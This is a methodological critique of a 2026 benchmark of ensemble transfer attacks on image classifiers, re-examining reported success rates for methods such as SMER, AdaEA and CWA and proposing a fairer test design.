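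The results of Wang and colleagues don't support their conclusion that equal weights are "suboptimal" and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform plain averaging. In the published averages, only AdaEA beats plain averaging, by 0.3 points. That lead comes entirely from one defence, HGD, because AdaEA's other gains and losses cancel out. On the transformer-type targets, only SMER beats plain averaging, and its lead comes from Swin. On the other three, both methods succeed in 50.8% of cases.

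Differences this small could easily be due to the choice of images. If two attacks have different outcomes on 10% of the images, the difference between their success rates on 1,000 images has a standard error of about one percentage point. The results therefore show only that AdaEA, SVRE and SMER gained little or nothing over equal weights here, not that equal weights are the best choice. CWA's deficit of 14.7 points is far too large to be due to the choice of images.

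Using more surrogates made a much larger difference. Plain averaging over the four CNNs fooled the transformer-type targets in 54.4% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the same base attack on ResNet-50 alone.

### Three rows that probably used one network

The Ghost Networks attack probably used only variants of ResNet-50, although according to the benchmark all eight attacks used the four CNNs simultaneously. It fooled ResNet-50 in 99.3% of cases, but VGG-16 in only 77.4%, MobileNet-v2 in 70.6% and Inception v3 in 51.6%. An attack with direct access to Inception v3 should fool it far more often than that. Plain averaging, SVRE, AdaEA and SMER each fooled all four CNNs in at least 95% of cases. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) also illustrates the method with variants of a ResNet-50.

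If so, the right baseline for Ghost Networks is MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. Ghost Networks beats that baseline by 14 to 20 points on each of the other three CNNs, and by an average of 8.6 points on ViT, PiT and Visformer. On Swin, however, it scores 9.9%, compared with 28.1% for the baseline. The Swin result may be a misprint, although the published average for Ghost Networks includes it.

The LGV and MBA rows are less clear. Both methods normally derive their members from one ResNet-50. LGV fooled Inception v3 in 80.6% of cases, well below the rates of the attacks that clearly used it as a surrogate, which suggests that LGV used a single network here too. MBA fooled each of the four CNNs in at least 96.5% of untargeted cases, but it could have done this with one surrogate network or several, because it transfers well between CNNs. Its targeted success rate was 97.1% on ResNet-50 and 39.4%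 on Inception v3, which also suggests a single network.

MBA's lead of 16.6 points over plain averaging on the four transformer-type targets may therefore come mainly from fine-tuning the surrogate, so it is weak evidence that MBA combines models better. In the same benchmark, DRA reached 82.0% on those targets with a single surrogate, which it fine-tunes to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution.

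Some attacks that used only an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate did as well or better. Maximin expected flatness (MEF) reached 81.6%, and OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, reached 94.8%. Such attacks typically compute many gradients per step. Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks across categories because an attacker can combine an ensemble with a better base attack. They did not test such combinations, so it is unknown how much an ensemble would add to the strongest single-surrogate attacks.

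### Defences that hardly distinguish the attacks

The results on three of the five defences add little information about transfer. Single-step FGSM on ResNet-50 scored 40.0% on the adversarially trained classifier, 26.8% on randomised smoothing and 15.8% on DiffPure. Plain averaging over four surrogates raised each score by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

These scores are probably inflated, because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, even on images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. I-FGSM on ResNet-50 transfers very badly but still scored 39.7% on the adversarially trained classifier, so that classifier may mislabel more than a third of the images without any attack.

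The attacks' scores differ more on HGD and NRP. Plain averaging scored 63.0% on HGD and 93.8% on NRP, compared with 17.9% and 58.5% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. But the benchmark's description of its settings doesn't name the classifier that receives the cleaned images in each defense. If NRP cleans images for one of the four surrogates, the 93.8% doesn't measure transfer to an unseen classifier.

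### Targeted results

For the targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues increased the number of iterations to 300 and added two methods designed for this task. SASD-WS trains a surrogate to have a flatter loss and rescales its weights to approximate an ensemble of pruned networks. RFCoA optimises robust features across several classifiers and is mainly intended for physical attacks. CWA and SMER were not in this test.

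| Attack | All 13 models | Four CNNs | Four transformer-type targets | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASD-WS | 42.2% | 79.6% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| MBA | 40.5% | 76.6% | 40.7% | 56.8% |
| Plain averaging | 26.2% | 84.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| RFCoA | 24.8% | 75.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| SVRE | 9.6% | 22.3% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| AdaEA | 8.0% | 25.9% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

Plain averaging scored 26.2% overall, almost entirely because of its results on the surrogates. It stayed below 1% on each transformer-type target, where SVRE did better despite a much lower overall average. MBA also beat SASD-WS on these targets, despite trailing it overall.

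SVRE and AdaEA mostly failed on the surrogates they attacked directly, so their low scores are weak evidence about transfer. AdaEA reached 78.2% on Inception v3 but no more than 19.9% on any other surrogate. Its weighting formula may be the cause. The adversarial ratio gives more weight to a gradient that leaves the other surrogates with high losses, which makes sense for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack tries to lower the loss. Suppose a surrogate's own step reduces its loss to 0.1, while a step along another surrogate's gradient leaves it at 1. The ratio of the two losses is 10, and the softmax then gives nearly all the weight to the gradient that helped less. Reversing the sign of every loss doesn't solve this, because the ratio stays the same. If the benchmark used the published formula unchanged, one poorly chosen surrogate could dominate the attack.

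The base attack, MI-FGSM, also seems unsuitable for the task. In the benchmark's single-surrogate tests, L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine at each step, used only ResNet-50 and made the four transformer-type networks return the target class in 73.7% of cases. Targeted transfer to these networks is therefore possible within the same budget and number of iterations, and plain averaging's failure is probably due more to its base attack than to its equal weights. MI-FGSM suits long runs poorly because, with the usual decay factor of 1, its momentum after 300 steps is a sum of 300 normalised gradients, so a new gradient can hardly change the direction. A more informative test would add each ensemble method to the same strong targeted attack and first check that the resulting attack fools the surrogates.

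### How the methods' authors could reply

The benchmark doesn't match the conditions in which several of the methods did best. AdaEA gained most with mixed ensembles on CIFAR-10 and with 20 steps, but the benchmark's ensemble contains only CNNs. SVRE's clearest improvement with MI-FGSM was on held-out, normally trained CNNs, but the benchmark uses all four of its undefended CNNs as surrogates, so none are held out.

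The 2026 benchmark has no adversarially trained surrogates, and without them CWA also trailed MI-FGSM on transformers in the original CWA paper's tests. In the benchmark, CWA fooled ResNet-50 in only 87.1% of cases but the other three surrogates almost every time. CWA visits the surrogates in a fixed order with very large inner steps. If ResNet-50 came first, as it does in the benchmark's list, updates for the later surrogates may have undone part of its contribution, and a smaller inner step might have helped.

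The evidence is strongest for SMER, which two other research groups found to be well ahead of plain averaging. The table gives each method's lead over plain averaging in percentage points, always with MI-FGSM as the base attack. None of the three papers introduced any of the four methods.

| Comparison | Surrogates | Targets | SVRE | AdaEA | CWA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four CNNs | Four transformer-type networks | −0.2 | −0.3 | −14.7 | +0.9 |
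| *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* | Four CNNs | Two CNNs, two transformers, four defences | +7.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +7.8 |
| Zou and colleagues | Two CNNs, two transformers | Eight CNNs | +5.2 | – | −2.0 | +8.0 |
| Zou and colleagues | Two CNNs, two transformers | Nine transformers | −2.2 | – | +1.0 | +9.1 |

AdaEA and CWA never gain more than 1.2 points in these comparisons. SVRE's results vary with the targets. SMER gains about 8 or 9 points in every comparison except the benchmark. Surrogate family alone doesn't explain the exception, because *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* also used four CNNs and still found this gain. The cause could be differences in the exact networks, the targets or the code.

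SMER also computes four times as many gradients as plain averaging. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that running plain MI-FGSM for more steps wouldn't make up the difference. Using the extra gradients to average over random or transformed copies of the image might, but none of these comparisons tests that.

### Other independent tests

*TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested ensemble attacks that use queries to refine their perturbations, as BASES does, against baselines without this refinement. Its 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet varied the pairing of surrogates and targets and included robust targets. The existing methods failed to generalise to the harder settings, and queries brought little or no benefit. These results contradict the published claims for such attacks and strengthen the suspicion that BASES owes much of its success to favourable surrogates and repeated attempts.

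*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on deployed image services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. The study combined surrogates, training data and attack algorithms in 180 ways, producing 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks. Single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones, and no surrogate architecture was best overall. The study didn't test ensembles, but its results suggest that an advantage measured on a few public ImageNet models may disappear on a service with different training data and labels.

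They also found that transfer was much more closely related to the Euclidean length of the perturbation than to the largest change to any pixel. Two attacks with the same budget of 16/255 can differ considerably in Euclidean length, because one may move far more pixel values to the limit. Some of a new method's apparent advantage could therefore come from longer perturbations. Larger steps may have helped ViT-EnsembleAttack partly by making its perturbations longer.

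In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They argue that untargeted tests with a budget of 16/255 can overstate transfer, because a large distortion may damage an image enough to confuse many models that have no shared weakness. They name the benchmark's code framework, TransferAttack, as an example of the usual protocol. They mainly propose untargeted tests at 4/255, supplemented by targeted tests at 16/255. They don't recommend targeted tests at 4/255, because most attacks then succeed almost 0% of the time.

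The benchmark's results allow a rough check of the distortion argument. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16, so no attack within the budget can produce a much larger perturbation. FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled the four transformer-type targets in only 16.0% of cases, compared with 54.4% for plain averaging over four surrogates. The size of the perturbation therefore explains little of the ensemble's success on these targets. Its pattern may still matter, since some perturbations may damage an image more than others of the same size. The distortion argument is stronger for the adversarially trained classifier, where FGSM came within 3.4 points of plain averaging.

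Their protocol allows only one surrogate, which excludes ensemble attacks, so it provides no new ranking of the methods in the benchmark. Repeating the 2026 comparison at 4/255 would show whether the methods still perform about equally when success is harder.

### What a fair test would keep fixed

SMER and plain averaging differ by one point in the benchmark. Choices other than the ensemble method, such as the fusion rule and the surrogates' model families and training recipe, can change attack success by far more.

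A fair test would give every method the same number of gradient evaluations per image and report any extra forward passes, memory and training separately. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation a method uses, though their results don't include it. Plain averaging should be allowed to make good use of its evaluations, for example by averaging gradients over transformed copies of the image. All methods should use the same fusion rule, base attack and step size, unless one of these is being tested. Each method's remaining settings should be tuned with equal effort on models that don't appear in the final test.

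The targets should include CNNs from families not represented among the surrogates, transformers, and models trained in other ways, such as CLIP. Results on the surrogates belong in a separate column. The test should use only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues do. This would remove the errors that inflate the benchmark's scores on defended models.

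Results also depend on the exact pretrained weights. The torchvision library now supplies ResNets trained with stronger image augmentation, which makes them more robust, and Wang and colleagues recommend using these weights. They make the test more realistic when the ResNet is the target, but they may reduce transfer when it is a surrogate, as augmentation with CutMix did. Papers should identify the version of the weights, because two that both report using a "ResNet-50" may have used surrogates of very different quality.

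An attacker normally has to send an image file, but some studies test perturbations with fractional pixel values that a standard file can't store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG before testing them. PNG only requires rounding to whole pixel values, but JPG compression alters the perturbation and can push some pixels beyond the budget. Researchers should name the format and measure the perturbation again after saving.

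Finally, results from one set of four surrogates can't show whether a method works well with ensembles in general. A pool of 20 networks contains 4,845 possible sets of four. Researchers could draw ten at random, run every method on each, and compare the methods within each set. If the difference between two methods varied across sets with a standard deviation of 5 points, ten sets would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 3.6 points at 95% confidence. That would be enough to confirm a gain of 8 points like SMER's, but estimating a difference to within one point would take about a hundred sets.
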